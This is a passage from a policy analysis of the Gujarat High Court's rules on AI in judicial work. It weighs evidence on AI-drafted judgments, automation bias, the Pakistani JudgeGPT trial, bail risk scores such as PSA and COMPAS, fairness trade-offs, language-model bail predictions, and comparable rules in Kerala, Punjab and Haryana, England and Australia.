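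These results support the claim that reviewers in a hurry simply approve what they are given. They also show that hurried people make many mistakes without AI. A Gujarat judge who writes 30 judgments in a busy month will get some of them wrong, and the High Court's question is whether AI drafts would lead to more of these errors or fewer.

The case for forbidding AI drafts depends on how often the draft is wrong as well as how often the judge notices. Suppose one AI draft in 20 contains a serious error and judges catch four out of five. One judgment in 100 then contains a serious error. If a better system makes such an error in one draft in 1,000 and complacent judges catch none, the rate falls to one in 1,000. Agarwal's prediction that judges will stop checking could therefore come true while judgments become more accurate.

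Such a system could still repeat one mistake about limitation periods in every similar case if hundreds of judges used it, with no conflicting ruling from another judge to alert an appeal court. Agarwal's argument about judicial independence also does not depend on how accurate the system is, because she objected to AI's influence "however certain" it is.

### Reasons as a record of the decision

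Judges give reasons so that the losing side knows why it lost and an appeal court can check the result. The reasons serve these purposes only if the judge relied on them to decide. A judge who decides to evict a tenant and then asks AI for the reasons will get a persuasive case for eviction. If the judge had decided the other way, the same program would have written an equally fluent judgment for the tenant. An appeal court would then be checking an argument that played no part in the decision.

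If the AI also suggested the result, its text may not even show how it reached that result. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, said in an April 2026 lecture that AI systems produce plausible legal arguments, but that it is unclear whether these explain their actual decisions, according to the law school's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* Worledge and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found the same problem in LLMs' explanations generally.

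Reasons that judges write themselves are also an imperfect record of how they decided. In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that earlier researchers had given to 31 US federal judges. The versions of the case differed in how sympathetic the defendant seemed and in whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges' decisions but precedent did not. The reverse was true of GPT-4o. A judge who lets sympathy affect an appeal is unlikely to say so in the judgment. Posner calls the public justification of decisions the "official story" and argues that it often differs from how judges decide.

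A better argument for the ban is that writing tests a decision. A judge writing out the reasons may notice a flaw in them, such as an impossible date or a seemingly honest witness whose account contradicts a sale deed. A fluent AI draft can hide such flaws. Many professional writers would recognise this, but none of the experiments measured how often writing changes a judge's mind. The benefit must also vary a great deal, from a disputed murder trial, where writing the judgment may test the verdict severely, to an undefended claim for unpaid rent, where writing a standard judgment tests very little.

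### An accountable person and public trust

Paar (2026) argues that a legal system could accommodate AI judges only by radically rethinking what courts are for in a democracy. That argument applies most clearly to a machine that decides alone. When a judge reviews and signs an AI draft, the parties can still hold a named person responsible. Clause 11 makes that judge answerable for every word, so the ban adds nothing to the judge's formal responsibility.

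A judge who writes the draft may be better able to explain the decision, since people can usually defend reasons they worked out themselves. Some people also simply prefer human decisions regardless of the results, and no experiment could refute that preference. Posner said of close cases, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it." Many litigants probably share his view.

Public trust, which Agarwal named as the policy's aim, is easier to study. American judges have also raised concerns about it. LegalTech Monitor (2026) reports that Judge Edith Jones, writing for the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court, quoted a senator's statement that the public must not think judges outsource their judgment to AI.

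*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants. Participants rated the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation. They thought the algorithm alone was less fair than the human. Adding a human reviewer removed the difference, even when the reviewer gave the recommendation only minimal scrutiny. The difference disappeared completely among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026) similarly found that people viewed joint human–AI decisions much like human ones.

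Taken at face value, these results undermine the argument from public trust, because they suggest that most people would accept a reviewed AI draft. But they also give the High Court a stronger argument than the one Agarwal made. If people trust a decision equally whether the judge spent an hour on it or a minute, the court cannot rely on public opinion to reveal when review has become careless. Chen and colleagues use the term "human-washing" for this risk that a nominal human check makes a flawed process look legitimate. A court that wants to deserve trust therefore has to set its own standard for review, and a ban is one option.

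The evidence may not carry over fully to India. Chen and colleagues compare political and racial groups that suggest an American sample, and their participants considered recommendations rather than AI-written judgments. Indian litigants might react more sharply, especially after months of news about nonexistent precedents.

### Drafts by clerks and assistants

Judges in many countries sign judgments that a law clerk drafted. A clerk's draft can anchor a judge, a busy judge can approve it too quickly, and its reasons come from someone else. The policy doesn't address these problems with clerks' drafts. Clause 8.4 forbids a Gujarat judge to sign a judgment that AI wrote, but not one that a legal assistant wrote, even if the assistant is a recent graduate.

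Unlike AI, a clerk may have sat through the hearing, can explain why the draft leaves out a document, and can be disciplined. The most important difference is probably speed. A clerk who needs two days to draft a judgment gives the judge time to think about it, while AI could deliver 50 drafts in a morning. The judge's reading would then be the only thing slowing the court down. Because the Gujarat High Court ranks trial judges by output, they would face considerable temptation to read quickly.

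These differences justify stricter rules for AI drafts than for human ones, but they less obviously justify a complete ban. Comparing AI drafts with a good clerk's may also make the present system look better than it is. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports that judges in Pakistan, whose trial courts share a colonial origin with India's, have little help with research and drafting. If a trial judge in a small Gujarati town is in the same position, the alternative to an AI draft is usually the judge's own hurried draft.

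### How well AI performs a judge's tasks

A poor draft is harder to review. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), LLMs sat the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, and experienced members and judges assessed the results. They found "cardinal errors" of legal logic and procedure, and said that a written ruling would be "disqualified outright" in real conditions. One comment said the text "looks legitimate until you read it carefully", which is a danger when the judge is short of time.

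*Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) found nearly the opposite. Respondents compared judgments written by people and by chatbots, and preferred the chatbots' in key respects. Claude 3 stood out, and respondents often mistook its judgments for human work. Even Llama 2, the weakest model, scored higher than the human drafts for comprehensiveness and accuracy.

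The two findings may be compatible. Examiners who know the correct answer will notice errors that other readers miss in a well-organised text, and a judge reviewing a draft in an unfamiliar area of law may miss them too.

Claude 3 and Llama 2 are now several generations old, and AI has improved greatly since both studies. In Posner's more recent work, human judges gave inconsistent answers to a complicated choice-of-law problem, which required deciding which jurisdiction's law applied, and they sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The AI models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School. The objection that AI drafts are too poor to be worth reviewing is therefore weak and will probably get weaker.

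An LLM's answer to a question of interpretation can also depend on how the judge phrases it, and this problem is harder to detect. In one American case, a federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) argues that LLMs are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers, in reply to scholars and judges who would let LLMs interpret contracts and statutes.

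In November 2026, Justice Pratibha Singh of the Delhi High Court described a case in which a lawyer had relied on ChatGPT to show that a luxury footwear brand was the best known for spiked shoes. When her office changed the prompt, the tool named other companies, according to Bar and Bench's *Develop dedicated AI platforms for courts to protect confidentiality*. A judge who asks for one draft sees one answer, and may never learn that a slightly different prompt would have produced the opposite result. Checking every citation would not reveal this. The risk is greatest in close cases, where a judge also has the most reason to want help.

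Following rules flawlessly may not be enough to make a good judge. Posner pointed out that law students apply rules as rigidly as AI does, and asked whether anyone would want students to be judges. Agarwal drew a similar distinction in Sikkim between intelligence and judicial wisdom, which for her means deliberately applying legal principles to do justice. The experiments show how AI and judges differ but don't establish which decides better, so someone who values predictability above discretion could prefer the AI.

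### Speed and quality with AI help

Several trials have measured how AI affects people's legal work. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant on GPT-4.1 for the Los Angeles debt cases and tested it with 66 law students, half of whom worked without it. The assistant suggested whether each legal requirement was met and quoted the passages it relied on. Students who used it were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster.

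Students who used the assistant also did better than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, so they were not simply approving its suggestions. They followed some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students got right, but caught most of the assistant's mistakes.

The students could check each suggestion quickly because it was a narrow yes or no with a quotation attached. A judgment's conclusion that a witness was honest doesn't rest on a single quotation. The trial is therefore more relevant to clause 8.3, which bars AI from sorting or evaluating evidence, than to the ban on drafting. It suggests that clause 8.3 may make Gujarat's courts somewhat less accurate as well as slower, at least in routine debt cases.

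Worledge and colleagues summarise two earlier trials with less encouraging results on quality. In one, 59 law students who did legal drafting with GPT-4 saved a lot of time, but the quality of their work hardly changed. In the other, with 206 law students, AI highlighting of legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% with no measured loss of quality, but AI summaries alone saved no time and did not improve quality.

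In the largest trial, Mehmood and colleagues worked with 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half of the national total. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4 models that searches 128,292 Pakistani judgments and 943 statutes and cites its sources in footnotes. They randomly assigned 1,197 judges to receive the tool and training in how to use it, 180 to receive the tool and a general course on technology and law, and 182 to a control group that took only the general course. Judges trained to use the tool sent about 212 more prompts than the control group, while those who received the tool and the general course sent about 25 more.

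In a district with the median share of trained judges, about 20%, courts closed 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. Appeals did not become more frequent. Mehmood and colleagues also had an LLM compare judgments each judge wrote before and after the training. It preferred the later judgment in about 59% of comparisons for trained judges and 42% for the control group. Two Pakistani lawyers agreed with the LLM's choices 71% of the time, nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

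The increase in closed cases is surprisingly large given how little the trained judges used AI. If a fifth of the judges raised a district's total by 6.3%, they must have closed roughly 30% more cases on average, unless their colleagues benefited too. Yet the trained judges sent only about five prompts a week over the first 40 weeks, while the average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month.

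Part of the increase may have another cause. The researchers assigned judges at random, but the share of trained judges in a district also depended on how many had volunteered there. The court records cover only one year after the training began, and higher courts will take several more years to decide whether the judgments were correct. The evidence that quality did not fall is more reassuring, although a badly reasoned judgment can go unappealed if the loser has run out of money.

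The trial also does not show what would happen if the High Court repealed clause 8.4. In about a fifth of the prompts, judges asked JudgeGPT to assess the right decision, supply reasoning or write an order without much input from them, all of which Gujarat forbids. In another fifth, the judge had already reached a conclusion and wanted text written, edited or formatted, which Gujarat allows only in part. Most of the rest were questions about law and procedure. The training steered judges towards using the tool to summarise and to improve their own text, and away from having it write whole documents. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from uses that clause 7 already permits.

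The training also discouraged judges from asking AI open-ended legal questions, because the answers are especially prone to hallucination and hard to check. Yet a Gujarat judge without an approved tool may use AI for little other than such questions.

### The backlog

The case against the ban draws much of its strength from court delays. Free Press Journal's *Using AI In The Courts* (2026) put India's pending cases at about 50 million when it reported on the policy, and the law minister's figure for July 2026 was 56.4 million. Gujarat's lower courts alone have nearly two million pending cases, more than all of Pakistan's trial courts, which had about 1.85 million in 2024.

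A person who has waited eight years for a ruling on family land might reasonably prefer one drafted by AI and reviewed by a judge this year to one written by the judge in three years. The High Court does not weigh this added delay in the policy, although it mentions in the preamble that AI could speed up justice.

It is uncertain how much time AI drafting would save. Judges in the Pakistani trial reported spending 16.2 hours a week on legal research and writing judgments. If AI cut that by a quarter, a judge would gain about four hours a week. That is substantial, but it would not prevent delays caused by absent witnesses or lawyers seeking adjournments. Free Press Journal argues that AI cannot speed up the consideration of cases while India has only one High Court judge for every 1.87 million people.

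Appointing judges would probably do more. Filling the district judge posts that were vacant in Gujarat in January 2025 would have increased the number of district judges by about 45%. That takes years of recruitment and a larger salary budget, whereas a court can introduce software fairly cheaply. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saved Pakistan's judicial system about $38 for every dollar spent on it, though this figure depends on the surprisingly large increase in closed cases. A state can do both, and the shortage of judges does not justify banning tools that would help the judges it has.

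### Use that nobody reports

A ban may also hide AI drafting without ending it. Posner expects judges to rely on AI more and more, without always acknowledging it. The Pakistani trial offers some support for this, because it suggests that many judges will find their own tools when a court does not provide one. Judges in the control group received no AI tool, yet about 55% of them later described themselves as frequent users of generative AI. They had volunteered for a course on technology, so they may have been keener on it than most judges.

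In Gujarat, the threat of discipline should deter some judges from drafting with AI. But careful AI drafting is hard to detect, so the ban most affects judges who obey rules even when nobody is looking. Those who disobey have good reason to use a private account at home, which may put confidential facts on a company's servers. They also cannot ask a colleague to check the AI's work, and the court cannot learn from their mistakes.

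Allowing AI drafts also has risks, because it would encourage careless judges as well as careful ones to use them, and some judges who now write their own judgments would stop. None of these studies tests whether open use with imperfect review would do more harm than a smaller amount of secret use.

A court-run system could avoid part of this choice. Singh argued in November that courts need dedicated AI platforms because judges cannot upload confidential files to public ones. Such a platform could require the judge to enter the findings, the main reasons and the result before it produced any text, and keep that entry with the draft and the signed judgment. The judge would decide before seeing an AI answer, and an appeal court or an inspector could later check whose reasoning the judgment contained.

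This would save less time than a draft made straight from the case file. It would also not satisfy someone who believes judges must find the words themselves to be sure of what they think.

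## What is known about AI in bail and sentencing decisions?

Researchers have studied AI in bail decisions for longer than they have studied AI-written judgments, mostly in the United States. The policy's ban on AI in bail and sentencing covers two kinds of tool. A statistical risk score estimates how likely a person is to miss a hearing or commit another crime. A large language model can give an opinion on whether to release someone, or draft the order.

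### What the judge has to weigh

The Punjab and Haryana High Court's March 2023 bail order in *Jaswinder Singh @ Jassi Versus State of Punjab and another* shows how many factors can matter in a bail decision. The applicant was in custody over a group attack in Ludhiana in which one man died. Justice Anoop Chitkara considered the evidence against him (a victim had named him, and the police had recovered a blade from him), the cruelty of the attack, his record, and the risk that he would reoffend or abscond. The applicant also claimed parity, the principle that a court should treat people accused in the same case alike.

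Chitkara refused bail. He noted that five witnesses had already testified, but he asked the trial court to try to finish the trial by the end of July because of the time the man had spent in custody.

Theft is normally punishable by up to three years in prison, a fine, or both. Within that range, the judge considers how serious the offence was, the person's age, record and circumstances, and the prospect of reform. The risk of reoffending is only one of these considerations. Even with a perfect prediction of that risk, the judge would still have to decide how much punishment the theft deserved.

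A mistake about bail takes effect the same day. If the judge wrongly refuses it, the accused stays in jail while a lawyer prepares another application, and although a higher court can correct the order, it cannot give back the time. In the 42,654 cases for which *IBPS*, a study of Indian bail judgments (Srivastava, Raj and colleagues, 2025), could calculate time in custody, the median was 100 days by the time the High Court ruled, and the average was about 255. More than 75% of India's prisoners in December 2022 were undertrials, people not yet convicted of the alleged offence. Wrongly releasing someone can do harm just as quickly, for example if the accused threatens a witness.

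### How a risk score works

To build a score, researchers take past cases with known outcomes, find which facts tended to go with missed hearings or new arrests, and give each fact a number of points. A simple score might add two points for an earlier missed hearing, two for a violent conviction and one for being under 23. A 21-year-old who once missed a hearing would get three points. If 30% of past defendants with three points missed a hearing, the estimate for this defendant is also 30%. The estimate is an average for people who share a few facts, and it leaves out everything else, such as a new job or a sick parent at home.

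Dozens of American jurisdictions use the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which considers a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the defendant's risk of missing court and risk of new criminal activity from 1 to 6, and flags a high risk of violence. A local formula then turns these scores into a release recommendation. COMPAS, a commercial product, draws on 137 questions, and its maker did not disclose the full calculation, according to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*.

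These scores predict better than chance, but not by much. Advancing Pretrial's *PSA Research* reports results from one American county. When comparing a randomly chosen person who went on to new criminal activity with one who did not, the PSA ranked the first as riskier about 61% of the time, against 50% by chance. For violent crime, the figure was 66%.

### Equal calibration, unequal errors

A risk score can be equally well calibrated for two groups, so that a given score implies the same risk in both, and still produce more harmful errors for one of them. Suppose a tool labels 1,000 people in each group as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of those labelled high risk and 20% of those labelled low risk would reoffend if released. The groups differ only in how many people get each label.

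| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, would reoffend | 300 | 120 |
| High risk, would not reoffend | 200 | 80 |
| Low risk, would reoffend | 100 | 160 |
| Low risk, would not reoffend | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate (share who would reoffend) | 40% | 28% |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600, or 33% | 80 of 720, or 11% |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless people who get the high-risk label. It is three times as high in group A, although the label means the same in both groups. If judges jailed everyone with the label, a harmless member of group A would be three times as likely to go to jail as a harmless member of the other group.

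The general relationship is:

false positive rate = [p ÷ (1 − p)] × [(1 − v) ÷ v] × (1 − m)

Here p is the base rate, v is the share of people labelled high risk who would reoffend, and m is the share of reoffenders labelled low risk. If two groups have the same v and m but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ, unless the high-risk label is never wrong. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a score therefore cannot meet all these standards of fairness at once. Someone still has to choose which kind of equality matters most, although better engineering can reduce the number of errors.

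The dispute over COMPAS was largely about which measure of fairness to use. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* followed 7,214 defendants in Broward County, Florida, for two years. Among those who did not reoffend, 45% of black defendants had a medium or high score, compared with 23% of white defendants. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores meant much the same for both groups. ProPublica's figures largely support this, since 63% of black defendants and 59% of white defendants with medium or high scores reoffended. The two sides were measuring different things, and they could both be right because the overall reoffending rates in the data differed, at about 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

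*ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found a mistake in how the journalists had built the dataset. The mistake raised the overall reoffending rate from the correct 36.2% to 45.1%, but it had little effect on the false positive rates, so the main finding still held.

ProPublica counted new arrests, so a group's recorded base rate also rises if the police arrest its members more readily for the same conduct. Clause 3.5 of the Gujarat policy, as reproduced on TaxGuru, warns that AI may perpetuate bias by gender, religion, caste, ethnicity or economic status. A score built on Indian police records could do so even if caste and religion were not inputs, because the arrest data would reflect any difference in policing.

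Courts have also used COMPAS scores in sentencing. In *State v. Loomis*, the American case that the Supreme Court of India's white paper cites, a defendant objected that he could not examine the secret formula behind his score. Wisconsin's highest court upheld his sentence in 2016. It allowed judges to consider such scores if they came with written warnings about their limits, but not to treat them as the deciding factor.

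### Do judges decide better with a score?

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Policy Digest Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* describes an encouraging early study from 2017. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a program on several years of New York City arrests to see whether it could improve on judges' predictions of who would miss court. In their simulation, releasing the lowest-risk people first cut missed appearances by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing missed appearances.

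A simulation of this kind has missing data, because nobody knows what the people in jail would have done if released. It also assumes that judges would follow the program. A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided the second problem by testing what officials did with a real score. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report that a clerk gave the decision-maker a printout of the PSA only when the case number was even.

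Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) reported the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Seeing the PSA score changed officials' decisions, but the trial found no significant change in new criminal activity, missed hearings, days in jail or racial fairness. Among people with a score of 5 for new criminal activity, the share released without having to pay fell from 58% to 45% when officials saw the PSA. New criminal activity followed in 28% of all cases with the PSA and 27% of those without it.

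Danser and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA separated risky from safe defendants poorly in Dane County, and requiring bail made little difference to how defendants behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a signature but not if they had to pay. A better prediction could hardly have improved the result for everyone else.

Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Triage Score* that risk scores have a basic weakness because they estimate what a person will do if released without bail, not how bail would change that. For example, two accused people who each have a 40% risk of missing court may need different orders, because one would come if he had to report to a police station every week and the other would ignore that condition.

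The 2026 study also reports a PSA trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, where judges decided from paper files without a hearing. Judges who did not see the PSA demanded cash bail despite its recommendation of release without payment in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% for judges who saw it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 early cases from the Wisconsin trial and concluded that following the PSA automatically would have led to more unnecessary cash bail than leaving the decision to the judge. Since the PSA was stricter than judges in Wisconsin but more lenient in Utah, nobody can safely predict its effect in Gujarat.

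Evidence also suggests that most judges add little by overruling a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studied bail judges in an American city between 2016 and 2020. NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024) reports that judges detained 12% of the people the algorithm marked for release and released 54% of those it marked for detention. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, apparently by using facts it lacked, such as a drug problem or whether the person could afford bail.

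The weaker judges also overreacted to recent events. After hearing about a serious violent felony allegedly committed by someone on pretrial release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them next.

This is compatible with the Wisconsin results. Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that released the same number of people, while Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations. A score can rank people by risk better than a judge does even if the cut-off for detention is badly chosen.

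A recommendation can affect a judge's decision more than the prediction behind it. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied Kentucky, where bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, points out that judges changed their decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, who may, for example, face less criticism for following it if the released person commits a crime. A judge in Gujarat would not have this protection, because clause 11 rules out blaming the tool.

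### Asking a language model about bail

India's best-known example of a chatbot in a bail case is the Ludhiana order. Chitkara set out his reasons and found no case for bail in paragraphs 5 to 8. Then, under the heading "Post-Reasoning", he reported asking ChatGPT about the law on bail when attackers have acted with cruelty. He added that the reference was "only intended to present a broader picture" and was not an opinion on the merits, and he told the trial court to disregard it. Jhalnia describes the case as a court using ChatGPT "in deciding a bail plea", which is broader than the order supports.

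The order of the paragraphs doesn't prove the order in which the judge reasoned, but his reasons didn't depend on ChatGPT's answer. ChatGPT replied that judges may be less willing to grant bail after cruel violence, although defendants are presumed innocent and may still get bail. It cited no statute or judgment. A Gujarat judge could probably ask the same question as general research, unless one reads clause 8.1 literally.

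Few studies have compared a language model's bail decisions with a judge's. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3 the facts that go into the PSA and asked it to choose between release and cash bail for each Wisconsin defendant. It was harsher than the judge and made more mistakes overall, mostly by choosing cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. Llama 3 is now old, and it was given only 12 facts about each person, while the judge also had a police account of the arrest. A current model with the whole file would probably do better, but it still couldn't predict with certainty who will flee.

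*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five newer models, including versions of ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on short invented cases. A person's prestige influenced the models less than it influences people. But the models had a stronger tendency than people to see victims as morally good, which could lead to a harsher sentence for the same act. Irrelevant factors can also affect human sentencing. In an experiment the paper cites, the roll of loaded dice affected how severe a sentence people chose.

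### Models trained on Indian bail orders

Srivastava and colleagues ran the largest Indian test, collecting 150,430 bail judgments from the High Courts of Bombay, Kerala, Allahabad, Chhattisgarh and Jharkhand. They gave a small language model, Phi-4, the facts, charges and arguments in each case and asked it to predict and explain the result. Without special training, its predictions were right 47% of the time, and adding the text of the relevant statutes reduced this to 33%. After training on both past cases and statutes, it reached 79%.

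That is less impressive than it sounds, because the courts granted 76.7% of regular bail applications and 72.9% of applications for anticipatory bail, which people seek before an arrest. If the test cases had a similar mix, always predicting "grant" would have been right about three-quarters of the time. The trained model's precision was only 0.57, which suggests that it predicted the less common outcomes poorly. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance may have skewed their results.

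A deeper problem with using such a model to advise judges is that it learned what judges decided, not whether the people they released came back to court. If judges are too strict with young applicants, the model will be too strict as well. The case facts it was given also came from finished judgments, and a judge who has decided to refuse bail may describe the case in a way that makes refusal look justified. The data contain no Gujarat cases, no judgments in regional languages and no decisions of trial courts, where most bail applications begin.

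*Are Models Trained on Indian Legal Data Fair?* (Girhepuje, Goel and colleagues, 2023) tested for religious bias in a decision tree, a simple type of model, trained on 10,000 Hindi-language bail cases from Uttar Pradesh. Swapping Hindu and Muslim names, with everything else unchanged, changed the estimated probability of refusal by 23.7 percentage points overall. The change was 48 points for theft and 38 for dowry cases, but only 7.1 for murder.

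The bias favoured different groups in different types of case. A Hindu name was more likely than a Muslim one to turn a predicted refusal of bail into a grant in murder cases, but more likely to turn a grant into a refusal in dowry cases. These comparisons covered only 11 murder predictions and three dowry predictions, so they are weak evidence of a general pattern.

Girhepuje and colleagues stress that their results do not show bias among judges. The model may have learned more about Hindu defendants because there were more of them. Its input for each case was also just five keywords and two crime categories, so a name could affect its prediction far more than it would in a model given the whole file. But the experiment shows that a bail model can pick up religious associations from ordinary court records without anyone intending it.

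### Does the evidence justify a complete ban?

The case against importing an American score is strong. The PSA depends on machine-readable criminal records, and even Utah's system could not handle some records from other states. The PSA has no input for parity, the cruelty of an attack or the stage of a trial, all of which mattered in the Ludhiana case. The research trials mainly concerned cash bail and followed defendants for about two years, whereas a criminal trial in India may last much longer. The mathematical conflict between different kinds of equality applies in any country, so someone would have to choose between them for a Gujarat score, and a court should not leave that choice to a software supplier.

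A risk score designed for India would first need data on what people did after their release, which neither Indian study has. Until someone collects these data, Gujarat loses little by banning risk scoring, which the Supreme Court's draft regulations would also ban.

The evidence against a permanent ban comes mainly from the weaknesses of human judges. If Gujarat's judges resemble those whom Angelova and colleagues studied, many of them refuse bail to the wrong people, and the policy does not address this. In Utah, judges who saw the score demanded cash bail less often. A similar effect could be valuable in India, where so many prisoners are awaiting trial, although a clear written guideline might achieve it without AI.

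The evidence on language models justifies caution more than a complete ban. The tests used old or small models, or invented cases, and none measured whether consulting a current model makes an Indian judge's bail decisions better or worse. Automation bias is a good reason to keep judges from seeing a chatbot's opinion before they decide, but a weaker reason to forbid general questions like Chitkara's, whose answers a judge can check against the law.

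Sentencing has been studied even less, since the field trials were all about bail. The argument for banning AI in sentencing depends more on principle. A risk score would lengthen one person's sentence because of what other people with similar records did, and many people would consider that unjust even if the prediction were accurate.

Some of the most useful help with bail requires no prediction. Indian law entitles many undertrial prisoners to bail once they have been detained for half of the maximum sentence for the alleged offence, or a third if it is their first. Ordinary software can identify these prisoners from their detention dates and a table of maximum sentences. Clause 7.5 also allows AI to produce statistical reports from court data, so the High Court could measure how often people on bail in Gujarat miss their hearings without assigning risk scores to anyone whose case is pending.

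## How do other courts draw the line?

Courts with written rules on AI generally agree that a judge must decide the case and take responsibility for the order. They disagree about whether AI may help with earlier work, such as looking up the law or summarising the file, and whether anyone else should be told that it helped.

Kerala's High Court published India's first AI policy for judges on 19 July 2025. Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI* lists its ten guidelines, which bind district judges and the staff, interns and law clerks who work with them. The Punjab and Haryana High Court sent a letter two days after the Gujarat launch. ThePrint's *Punjab and Haryana HC bars judicial officers from using AI tools* (2026) reports that the registrar-general asked district and sessions judges to direct their judicial officers not to use AI to write judgments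 or do legal research.

Judges in England and Wales have two documents to follow, both from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) gives advice on everyday use. *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, covers how the judiciary adopts and supervises AI tools. The High Court of Australia's *A Guide to the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 20 February 2026, applies to the justices and staff of that court, the highest in the country.

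| Court | Legal research | Improving a judge's language | An AI draft that the judge reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Allowed, with a check against the full text | Allowed, though clause 8.1 casts doubt on orders | Banned |
| Kerala | Approved tools only | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but AI may not reach the decision |
| Punjab and Haryana | Banned | Unclear | Banned |
| England and Wales | Not recommended for finding unfamiliar law | Not mentioned | No express ban |
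| High Court of Australia | Allowed for preliminary research | Allowed | Banned for substantive reasoning |

### Research

The Punjab and Haryana High Court has the strictest rule on research. Its letter, quoted by Bar and Bench, names ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta as examples and makes no exception for approved tools or for answers that a judge has checked. A trial judge in Chandigarh therefore may not ask AI for the leading cases on late appeals. Gujarat's policy allows a trial judge in Ahmedabad to do so, unless clause 8.1 is read literally.

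The letter states the whole rule in one sentence and does not define an AI tool. Read literally, it covers the AI search functions of commercial law databases. It could even cover an ordinary web search, because search engines now often show AI overviews with their results, as the High Court of Australia points out in its guide. The letter is addressed to the district judiciary, so it does not bind the High Court's own judges, two of whom had openly consulted ChatGPT in earlier cases.

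The ban targets the failure that Indian courts have documented best, as in the Vijayawada case. But a duty to verify citations would also have prevented that error, and it would burden careful judges much less.

In June 2026, the High Court of Jammu & Kashmir and Ladakh directed judicial officers to verify AI-generated citations independently before using them in orders, according to LiveLaw's *AI Cannot Replace Judicial Verification* (2026). *HC cautions Judicial Officers against blind reliance on AI, unverified citations* (Verma, 2026) reports that the court also warned against unverified precedents in general. The broader warning makes sense because a false citation does the same harm whether the judge took it from a chatbot or from a lawyer's old petition.

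In guidance for England and Wales, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary says AI may help judges recall material they would recognise as correct, but considers it a poor way to find new information they cannot verify. A judge who hears eviction cases every week would notice if a chatbot gave the wrong notice period, but would need more help and notice fewer mistakes when dealing with a shipping contract for the first time. In the shipping case, Gujarat's requirement to read the original judgment protects the judge better than a general warning, provided the judge has time to read it.

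The English advice may also be out of date. It warns that wrong answers from AI are "not infrequent", but AI models have improved greatly since October 2025. In June 2026 the UK government announced a trial of AI assistants for judges in the Crown Court, which hears serious criminal cases. The assistants' tasks would include legal research, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The trial does not necessarily contradict the guidance, which mostly warns about public chatbots.

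Gujarat's rule on research is much looser than Punjab and Haryana's and fairly close to Australia's, which permits "preliminary legal research" if the user checks the results against authoritative sources.

### Drafts and summaries

Gujarat's rule on drafting is stricter than England's and somewhat stricter than Australia's. The High Court of Australia bars AI from "drafting the substantive reasoning of judgments" and from any task that would replace a judge's discretion or independent analysis. This seems to allow AI to write less contentious passages, such as the history of an appeal, if a justice then verifies them. Read literally, Gujarat's clause 8.1 bans this as "judgment preparation".

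According to Scottish Legal News, the English position statement prohibits AI from determining the outcome of a case or displacing a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or use of discretion. It does not single out drafting. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) quotes the statement's requirement that the responsible judge review, verify and approve every AI output used in judicial work. An English judge could probably decide a case, give the reasons to an approved tool, and then correct and sign its text. In Gujarat, this would be misconduct under clauses 8.4 and 12.

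Kerala's wording is less clear. It prohibits using AI tools "to arrive at any findings, reliefs, order or judgment under any circumstances", which apparently does not cover a judge who has already decided a case and asks AI to write up the reasons. But the same guideline makes judges fully responsible for every part of a judgment, and another limits each approved tool to the purpose for which the court supplied it. The gap therefore makes little practical difference unless the High Court supplies a tool for drafting judgments.

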